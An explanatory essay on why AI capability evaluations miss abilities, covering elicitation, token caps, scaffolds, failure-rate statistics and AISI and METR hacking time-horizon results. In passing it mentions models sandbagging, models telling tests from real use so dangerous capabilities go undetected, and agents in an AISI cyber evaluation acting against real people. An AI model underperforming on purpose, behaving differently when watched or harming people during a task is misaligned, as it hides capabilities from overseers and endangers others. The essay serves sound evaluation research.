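# Preparedness costs of missing capabilities in AI evaluations

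## What capability evaluations are and who relies on them

A capability evaluation is a test, or set of tests, of what an AI system can do. AI developers run them before releasing a system, and governments, independent groups and university researchers also run their own. The results depend a good deal on how the evaluators set up the test. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no system AISI tested could finish the attack until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. A token is a small chunk of text, and the number of tokens a system reads and writes is a rough measure of the computation it uses.

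Anyone who saw only the cheaper result could reasonably have concluded that such attacks were beyond current AI, and put off preparing for them. A missed capability is one that a system has but an evaluation fails to show. Its preparedness cost is the avoidable harm and lost benefit that result when people learn of it too late to prepare. Whether that cost is large, and whether better testing would cost less, depends partly on the tests and partly on the people who act on the results.

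### What goes into a test

The core of an AI system is a model, a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To build one, developers feed a large neural network enormous amounts of data, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, to reduce its mistakes. The model's abilities come from this process rather than from code written line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, says that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do. The basic reason for testing a model is that nobody can determine its abilities from its design.

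Unlike a plain chatbot, which stops after it answers, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little or no human supervision. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in many steps. The same model can fail a task with one scaffold and complete it with another. A test therefore always measures a model together with a particular scaffold, token budget (the cap on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt) and amount of human help. A capability is something that an AI system can do under such conditions, so a claim that a system cannot do something is incomplete unless it specifies them.

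Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, usually graded automatically, for scoring and comparing systems. Benchmarks are quick to run and easy to compare, but they can have faults. SWE-bench, a well-known example, consists of 2,294 programming problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *The Evals Gap* (2024), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, reports that a significant number of these problems turned out to be underspecified or impossible to solve. No system could have earned full marks, and skilled engineers had to check the problems by hand to produce a cleaned-up version.

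Even when the tasks are sound, a system may not show its full ability. Elicitation means drawing out that ability through better prompts, more tools, extra computation or further training. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models, recommends checking whether a low score reflects limited ability or something else, such as a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging"). It is harder to know how much elicitation is enough. Success on a test proves that a model has an ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. Apollo Research wrote in 2024 that evaluators had no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried" or to use a test to put an upper limit on what a model can do.

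### Who runs the tests

Developers usually test a model first because they have access to it before anyone else. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common methods, which differ in the resources they require and the strength of the evidence they give. In a relative capability assessment, the developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. Consistently lower scores are grounds for judging the new model safe too. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique for a novice trying to make a biological weapon, and the developer tests whether the model can supply it. In a threat simulation, which comes closest to the real danger, novices work through a simulated version of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and evaluators compare the two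 groups' success rates.

In principle, a developer uses the more laborious method only when the easier one is inconclusive, though the Forum adds that practice is often more flexible. This order saves effort, but it also means that a falsely low score on the easier method can end the testing as well as understate the model's capabilities.

Governments have built their own testing bodies. Britain set up AISI in November 2023, and 10 other countries, including France and Japan, have since set up similar organisations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but note that it depends on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them hand models over.

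The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before public release, along with renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and the request has raised concerns about its independence. The public also cannot easily judge the official approach, because the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

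Academics and groups independent of companies and governments, such as Apollo Research and METR, also build and run evaluations. METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete. For *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) brought together researchers from universities, independent groups and AISI to design more realistic tests. Outside evaluators often struggle to get access to models. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to give outside evaluators access to models before release, and legal protection for testing that might otherwise breach the terms of service.

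Commercial auditors are about to join them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. However, an audit may only check whether a company follows its own procedures, without any new test of what its models can do.

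### Who acts on the results

AI developers make the most direct use of capability evaluations. Several have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must take some action, such as adding stronger safeguards. (Laws can set such thresholds too.) A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, some frameworks require specified safeguards, and others require a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

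In an older case, OpenAI rated its o1-preview model a "medium" risk for such weapons. The company could release the model because its rules at the time allowed the release of models rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. Apollo Research, which had tested the same model for other behaviour, found it hard to draw firm conclusions from its results, partly because it was concerned that the tests had not brought out everything the model could do.

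Developers sometimes add safeguards before tests confirm that a model has a dangerous capability. In 2025, several released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. How much damage a missed capability does depends a great deal on whether developers add safeguards only when tests find the capability or also when tests cannot rule it out.

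The European Union's AI Act also relies on evaluations. Under Article 51, one way a general-purpose model can be classed as having "systemic risk" is by having "high impact capabilities", which evaluators are to assess with technical tools, including benchmarks. When Apollo Research wrote about the provision in 2024, those capabilities had not yet been specified, so evaluators had to guess what to test for.

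Most other readers learn of the results second-hand. METR publishes a graph of AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated rate, such as half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kapoor and colleagues report that industry leaders, safety organisations and policy analysts have widely cited the graph as evidence of rapid progress, and that decisions about funding, regulation and safety investment increasingly rest on measurements like it. An electricity company deciding what to spend on computer security needs some idea of what attackers will be able to do with AI next year. A firm deciding which work to hand over to AI and a student choosing a degree also need some idea of what AI will be able to do, and the student probably has little more to go on than a chart in a news story.

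The evaluator knows the token budget, the scaffold and the reasons for each failure, while a minister or manager who relies on the results may get only a single number. AISI warns that scores from tests on restricted budgets can lead decision-makers to underestimate what agents can do, so it recommends reporting a curve of results across budgets.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a system's test performance before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Much of their account concerns scores that are too high. Test questions end up in training data, so a model may be repeating memorised answers. Multiple-choice formats allow shortcuts, and controlled tests leave out much of what makes real work hard. In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote working code, but people had to put considerable effort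 into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

Evaluations can also miss capabilities that a system has. Performance depends heavily on the prompt and the particular test examples, so it is difficult to show with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous. Researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Kapoor and colleagues note that an agent able to do a task may still fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, or because it reaches a limit on how many requests it may send.

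These two errors do not cancel out, because they can concern different things. A system may get too much credit for routine office work, where what matters is how it does on a typical attempt, and too little for a rare feat that somebody with money and patience could coax out of it, where what matters is its best attempt. In the *International AI Safety Report*, the warnings about overstatement are mostly about practical usefulness and the warnings about hidden ability are mostly about danger. The authors do not say which error is more common overall, so the evaluation gap by itself is no proof that tests generally underestimate AI. (Apollo Research's similar phrase, the "evals gap", refers to something else: a shortage of good tests compared with what high-stakes decisions require.)

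### The case for looking harder

For governments, unreliable tests worsen what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act before they have enough evidence may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait may leave society exposed. Finding capabilities earlier seems to ease the dilemma because it provides some of the evidence sooner. Kapoor and colleagues argue for realistic, well-resourced tests because what an AI system can do today only under favourable conditions may soon be widespread, and knowing about it early gives firms, institutions and policymakers time to prepare.

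The argument for spending more on detection has five premises and concludes that evaluators should test harder than they now do. For any particular capability, the conclusion follows only if all five premises are true, and each of them can be false.

1. Evaluations miss capabilities that systems have. This would matter little if misses were rare, or if they mostly concerned feats so expensive that nobody would attempt them outside a laboratory.

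2. Readers take a low score for low ability. Some surely do. But a reader who knows that the test was small may treat the score as a minimum, and a reader who already expects rapid progress may ignore it.

3. Preparation waits for a warning. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 did not wait for proof. Other institutions might do nothing even after a clear warning, in which case an earlier one would have changed nothing.

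4. A late warning causes avoidable harm. If a capability takes years to spread from the most advanced systems to everyone else, a delay of a few months in noticing it may still leave time enough. Some harm may also be unavoidable, however early the warning comes.

5. More testing would have found the capability for less than that harm. Tests cost money and expert time, they can raise false alarms, and a capability may escape even a generous test. They can also cause harm themselves: according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of them took sustained action against real people.

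## What counts as a missed capability

Whether an evaluation has missed a capability depends partly on what counts as having it. A system may fail a task 39 times and complete it on the fortieth attempt, which makes it unclear whether it has the capability.

### Having an ability and showing it

Philosophers have worked on the same problem for people. The simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) is that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. This gets most cases right, but it can miss abilities people have and credit them with abilities they lack. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses can still make putts like that. In an example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets meets the condition because she would take one if she chose to, but she is unable to take one because she cannot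 bring herself to choose to.

Jaster (2020) argues in *Agents' Abilities* that an agent can do something if she succeeds in a large enough share of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. A golfer can therefore miss a putt she is able to make, or sink one by luck without having the ability. How large the share must be and which situations are relevant depend on the context.

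Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the idea to AI models. They propose that a model can do X if, under some background conditions (such as a certain prompt and settings), it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was trying to do X. "Trying" here does not require a mind, and they offer a test for it. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the user writes "plus" instead of the symbol. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything, or one that has memorised the answer to that one question, gives the right sum but fails the first check.

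Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that AI researchers mostly use the distinction to question good results, and take bad ones at face value. Lakretz and colleagues, for instance, had found that people outperformed language models on sentences with deeply nested grammar, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

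### Why the definition needs conditions

Defining a capability as what a system can do under "ideal conditions" or "some background conditions" is too broad for deciding what to prepare for. Evaluators could hardly ever establish that a system lacks an ability, because nobody can search every possible prompt, tool and budget. A task that costs a billion dollars to complete would also count the same as one that costs ten dollars. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, want evaluators to specify the exact version of the system and its operating context, including its tools and the computation it may use. For preparedness, evaluators should also specify the amount of human help and the date, because people keep finding better ways to use the same model.

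There are two objections to making capabilities relative in this way. The first is that a relative definition seems to imply that a model gains an ability every time somebody writes a better prompt. Harding and Sharadin hold that a better prompt changes how well people draw out a capability without changing the capability itself. The more serious objection is that the definition might make misses impossible. If a system fails on a small budget, it cannot do the task on that budget, so the evaluator has made no mistake.

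Both objections no longer apply if the conditions are based on what the people of concern could arrange, rather than on what the evaluator happened to try. Let C be the set of all setups that fit within a stated budget, set of tools and amount of human help, using methods within reach on a stated date. A system has a capability relative to C if at least one setup in C lets it succeed, other than by coincidence, at or above a stated rate. An evaluation misses the capability if the system has it relative to C, the evaluators tested for it, and their results fail to show it. This can happen because evaluators try only a few of the setups in C and may never try one that works, or may try it too few times. If a better prompt was within reach all along, finding it later reveals a capability the system already had.

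The definition also handles the AI version of the red sweets example. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a refusal is poor evidence of inability if a user can get round it with a clever prompt or some cheap extra training. If the training worked so well that no setup in C made the model comply, the capability would be gone for the purpose of deciding what to prepare for. Harding and Sharadin concede that this case is awkward for their account, since the model might still succeed if it tried.

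A drawback is that evaluators may have to report several verdicts, because a system can have a capability relative to a government's resources but not a teenager's. The required success rate also has to vary, because for some harmful outputs, as Harding and Sharadin note, a single occurrence anywhere may be cause for concern.

### What a missed capability is not

An ability that nobody tested for is a gap in coverage rather than a false negative. Most abilities have no benchmark, and Harding and Sharadin think some, such as making new scientific discoveries or writing beautiful poetry, never will. A gap in coverage can leave society just as unprepared as a false negative, but pushing harder on the existing tests will not fix it. Evaluators need to think of more things to test.

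A system's unreliability is different from a missed capability, which is a fault in the evaluation. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a made-up example in which a model attempts each of ten tasks four times. In one version, it solves six tasks every time and the other four never. In another, it solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four. Both versions can average 60%, although the second can do three tasks that the first cannot. An evaluator who publishes the individual results has missed nothing, but one who runs each task only once may well see the second version fail a task it can do.

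A capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions, whereas a harmful tendency is what it does under ordinary ones. A model may be able to write a convincing threat and never do so unprompted. The distinction is not always clear, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* acknowledges that it has no precise way to separate skills from propensities. In practice the two need different tests, because an evaluator should give the system every advantage when looking for a capability but should not intervene when looking for a tendency. An evaluation can miss a capability because the model deliberately underperforms, the prompt is bad, or the budget is small.

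### Four hard cases

Suppose a system completes a task once in a thousand attempts. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.001, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three thousand give 95%. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability when p exceeds a small threshold, typically between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, which puts this case at the edge. The judgment should also depend on how many attempts a user can make and whether they can recognize a success. Someone looking for a software flaw can run thousands of attempts and check automatically whether any worked, so for that person the system has the capability. Someone following instructions for a dangerous experiment may get only one try, with no way to tell the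 good instructions from 999 bad sets. Evaluators also need to rule out chance, since a program that types random four-digit codes will open one lock in 10,000 without any skill.

Whether a system has a capability depends on the budget. If it can do a task only at a cost of a million dollars, a test that stops at a thousand dollars will not show that it can. The test has missed a capability if someone who might use the system would spend the million, such as a criminal group that expects to steal ten million, but not if the only possible users are curious students who would never spend that much.

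Suppose an agent finishes a task only after a person solves a CAPTCHA for it. The agent has the capability with a few seconds of human help, but not alone. Similarly, Harding and Sharadin note that a model might be unable to create malware even though inexperienced programmers can create it by using the model. A fraudster can solve the CAPTCHA, so an evaluator worried about fraud would miss a capability by scoring the run as a failure. If the evaluator is worried about an agent operating without human help, failure is a fair result for that attempt.

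The hardest case is a scaffold that somebody invents six months after the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a type of memory error) in a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them with one attempt each and 100% with several.

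The original 5% was a miss if a skilled programmer could have built the better scaffold from tools that already existed, because the evaluators should have tried it. If the scaffold depended on a later discovery, a claim about what attackers could do at the time was correct, but a claim that the model would stay harmless was wrong. Harding and Sharadin would sometimes treat a very complex scaffold as creating a new model. That may help when comparing models, but it does little to help a developer who has already released the old model widely.

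### What successes and failures prove

Under this definition, one working setup in C is enough to show that a system has a capability, but showing that it lacks the capability means ruling out every setup in C, including those nobody has thought of. In Barnett and Thiergart's terms, an evaluation can set a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper bound.

There is some disagreement about whether completing a task proves that a system has the capability. Barnett and Thiergart write that it "conclusively establishes" the capability, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that success on a single test does not establish one. They probably mean different things by "capability". An agent that breaks into a particular network has shown that it can break into that network, if only by luck, but not that it is good at breaking into networks. Where one break-in would be a disaster,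 all that matters is whether the agent can succeed at all.

A few failures in a row do not rule out a substantial success rate. If a system has the same chance of success p in each of n independent attempts, the probability that it fails all of them is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence level, we reject any value of p that would make this probability less than 5%, so the highest success rate compatible with n straight failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After five failures in five attempts, that is about 45%. A system that succeeds almost half the time will therefore fail all five attempts in about one test in 20. For larger n, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

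| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still compatible | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this rule to decide when a model effectively cannot solve a problem. After 128 failures the bound is about 2.3%, and any success rate below that counts as zero. This may be fine for comparing training methods, but it is much too loose for security. An attacker with a 2% chance per attempt who can make 200 independent attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator needs about 3,000 failures in a row to rule out a one-in-a-thousand success rate.

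These numbers apply only to the setup tested. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, explain why more attempts do not remove this limit. They model a score on a question as the sum of the system's true ability, random noise, and shifts caused by the wording of the question, the settings and the surrounding context. Repeating a test averages out the noise but not the shifts, because they push every attempt in the same direction and benchmark designers usually write only one wording for each question. Ten thousand more runs of GPT-4 Turbo with the old scaffold would have given a very precise estimate close to 5%.

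The calculation also assumes repeated attempts at one task. Five failures on five different tasks are evidence about the average success rate across tasks of that kind, but the system might still complete a sixth task on every attempt.

### When failure can support a claim of inability

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions that must hold before a failed test counts as good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. First, the evaluators must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. Second, the test task must be something a model has to be able to do to cause that harm. An agent that cannot write an exploit, for example, might still get into a network by tricking an employee out of a password. Third, the evaluators must have done enough elicitation. They cannot try everything, but they may be able to try harder than anyone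 they are worried about.

How much testing is enough depends on the actor of concern. Redwood Research describes the test team as a substitute for that actor, which works if the team is at least as capable. For example, 100 full-time contractors could stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably has more people than there are likely terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. If such a team tries hard to elicit a capability from a model and fails, it is reasonable to conclude that the terrorists would fail too.

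Evaluators can also have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training and permission to train it further on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse this way, but in 2024 they thought it extremely likely that existing ones overlooked important threats or did too little to elicit the model's capabilities. A well-funded state may have more expertise than any test team, and outsiders can't check because its abilities are secret. If attackers steal the model or can download it, most of the evaluators' advantages disappear.

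Even a good comparison can become outdated. Redwood Research concedes that no test team can stand in for the whole machine learning research community, whose later inventions might make a model much more dangerous. It proposes rerunning the tests periodically as methods improve. The test team can read the same published research as the terrorists, so it should keep its lead over them. Barnett and Thiergart's objection still holds against any claim about the model's absolute limits, but a failed test can support the narrower claim that nobody weaker than the test team is likely to elicit the capability with the methods known today.

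That claim doesn't help if the concern is a system acting on its own, since the system might use abilities that no human knows how to draw out. Retesting is also useful only if the developer can still respond to a bad result. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can't take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, even if a later test reveals the capability.

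## How limits on computing budgets lower measured capability

Evaluators usually give agents smaller budgets than a determined user could. They have to end each attempt at some point, so they cap the tokens, steps, hours or money an agent may use, and they count anything unfinished by then as a failure. These caps used to matter little, because older agents lost track of their work or never recovered from an early mistake, and a bigger budget usually didn't help them succeed. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI, found that this changed for hacking tasks around November 2025, and that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

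### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Even a skilled agent uses tokens at every step, and longer tasks have more steps. In July 2026 AISI examined 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks and found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. This minimum rose with the time a skilled human needs for the task. Roughly, a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. This seems to express human time as a power of tokens, because from the one-minute task to the hour-long one, human time grows 60-fold while tokens grow about 1,000-fold. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, which AISI has checked only for hacking and software.

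An agent fails any task that needs more tokens than the cap allows, even if it could do the task with a larger budget. Suppose an agent can do ten tasks, each of which needs twice as many tokens as the one before, from 100,000 for the first to 51.2 million for the last. The same agent finishes five tasks under a cap of 2.5 million tokens and nine under a cap of 50 million. Each doubling of the cap adds one task, or 10 percentage points, so the score grows with the logarithm of the budget.

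If evaluators end each attempt at its first success, an attempt that succeeds after 3 million tokens would also have succeeded under any larger cap. The share of successful attempts can therefore rise but not fall as the budget grows, so a score at one cap is a lower bound on the score at a higher one. If the share is still rising where the test stops, the bound is loose, because some of the failed attempts would have succeeded with slightly more tokens.

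*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports an extreme case from electrical engineering. With a cap of 115,000 output tokens, a model passed 1 of 48 attempts at a set of construction tasks, and in these runs it used up the budget before writing anything. With twice the cap, it passed 32 of 62. The paper warns that hitting the cap doesn't by itself identify the cause of a failure, since the model may also have used its simulation tools badly.

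Notifying the model of its budget cut the number of runs that hit the cap from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16. This complicates the usual way of drawing these curves, which is to do one long run and record its progress at each point. The METR note *metrics of model ability* (2026) points out that a person with a day for a job plans differently from one with a week. An agent that expects a big budget may look worse early on than one that knows its budget is small, and the curve would then exaggerate the benefit of extra tokens. The note says the size of this effect is unclear.

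### Fifty million tokens on hacking tasks

For the March study, AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. Each ran some of its private tasks on models from November 2025 or earlier. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each a round of acting and seeing the result. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so both organizations condensed the record of earlier turns to make room for more work.

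Both older and newer models performed better with larger token budgets, and the newer ones improved more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million, already a generous budget, would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and a 60% success rate would take about 2.4 billion in total. A small cap can therefore hide much of a model's capability, but evaluators can't expect to measure all of it by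 raising the cap.

AISI notes that it ran enough attempts to show that a larger budget helps, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely. It also could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model, and it mentions METR results suggesting that the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

Larger token budgets seem to improve performance on longer attacks too. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on attacks against simulated networks, including The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that no model AISI tested could complete with less than 30 million tokens. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no technical skill from the person running the agent. The researchers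 estimate that a human expert would need 14 hours for The Last Ones, while AISI estimated about 20 in its July account. Any measure based on human working time inherits this uncertainty.

### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tried the same thing outside hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Their main experiment, published in June, used three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released from May 2025 to March 2026. Its five benchmarks cover command-line work (TerminalBench), software repair (SWE-Bench Pro), expert-level mathematics (FrontierMath), hard questions from many academic fields (Humanity's Last Exam) and medical conversations (HealthBench). The researchers also reused AISI's data on The Last Ones and on 71 "capture the flag" exercises, in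 which an agent proves it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden piece of text. This brought the total to seven benchmarks and 12 models.

All six models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold, which replaced older parts of the record with a summary when the record grew too long. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a second model ended the attempt if the answers stayed essentially the same. In one condition, the model received feedback after each submission on whether its answer was correct (on HealthBench, it received a score), and the attempt ended once an answer was fully correct. In the other, it received only a message that its answer had been saved. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition.

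The researchers then compared the results at their own caps with those at the budgets other evaluators typically use:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 ± 1.0 |
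| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 ± 0.4 (benchmark's own scale) |

These are averages across the six models and both conditions. For the two big gains, the margin of error is almost as large as the gain. The FrontierMath gain is especially uncertain because the test had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is between one and two problems. I would not use these numbers to correct somebody else's score.

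The small gains on the two software benchmarks depend on the starting point. McFadyen and colleagues measured gains from the top of the typical range, 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator testing near the bottom of the range would considerably understate capability. Readers often can't tell where in the range a test was, because 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token budget.

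### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can beat an older one by solving tasks the older one could not (reach), by solving the same tasks more consistently (reliability), or by solving them with fewer tokens (efficiency). McFadyen and colleagues measured all three on six benchmarks, leaving out The Last Ones because it is a single task. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts, so a single lucky success did not count.

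Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks, were more reliable on all but HealthBench, and were more efficient on only four. Reach increased most on FrontierMath and the hacking exercises, where the gains came mostly from the harder tasks.

AI progress consists largely of reaching harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, so a fixed token cap can hide more of what each new model can do. If progress came mainly from efficiency, the cap would become less restrictive over time, because each new model would get more done with the same tokens. Progress on harder tasks is an average trend, and AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

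### What the budget does to time horizons

AISI tracks progress in hacking on a suite of self-contained exercises, using the time horizon at 80% success, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model completes 80% of the time. It timed experts on over a third of the exercises and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May, says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend. METR's results for software imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, similar to AISI's February estimate.

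All of AISI's estimates up to that point used a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI knew that the cap understated what the models could do, but kept it so that it could compare models over time. Without the cap, the best models succeeded at almost every task, and a horizon can only be calculated if a model starts to fail at some task length. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which was 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt even with the cap.

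In July AISI published estimates with the token cap raised from 2.5 million to 50 million. The horizon for the most advanced models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and one recent model's rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it is longer than any task in the May suite, so it probably comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the data.

The larger budget of 50 million tokens also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper for models from the past year. As a rough illustration, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows about sixfold in a year. If the trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow about seventeenfold. Someone planning next year's defences from tests with the smaller budget would underestimate both current capability and its growth.

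Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar effect in a study with ten security professionals. It estimated the best models' time horizon at about three hours, with a 50% success rate and a budget of 2 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, reports that rerunning one model's failures with 10 million tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Part of that rise may have come from the retry rather than the larger budget, since a model that fails a task once sometimes succeeds on a second attempt.

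### The latest models

The same caveat applies to the newest results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a configuration error gave them more initial access than intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

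Thesis9 reports AISI's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and that the results as a whole are "a floor, not a ceiling". The two Astra models both had perfect records, so on this test they differed in efficiency. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to break in was 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for its predecessor (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

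Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers harder challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

### Where more compute stops helping

On HealthBench, the scores of all six models levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found diminishing returns and an eventual plateau among models from every release period it examined. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), which studied agents that improve other models through further training, extra tokens helped on easier benchmarks, but on the hardest one about 14 million more led to only one more solved problem. The paper attributes this to agents using the extra tokens to refine a wrong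 initial strategy rather than to find a better one.

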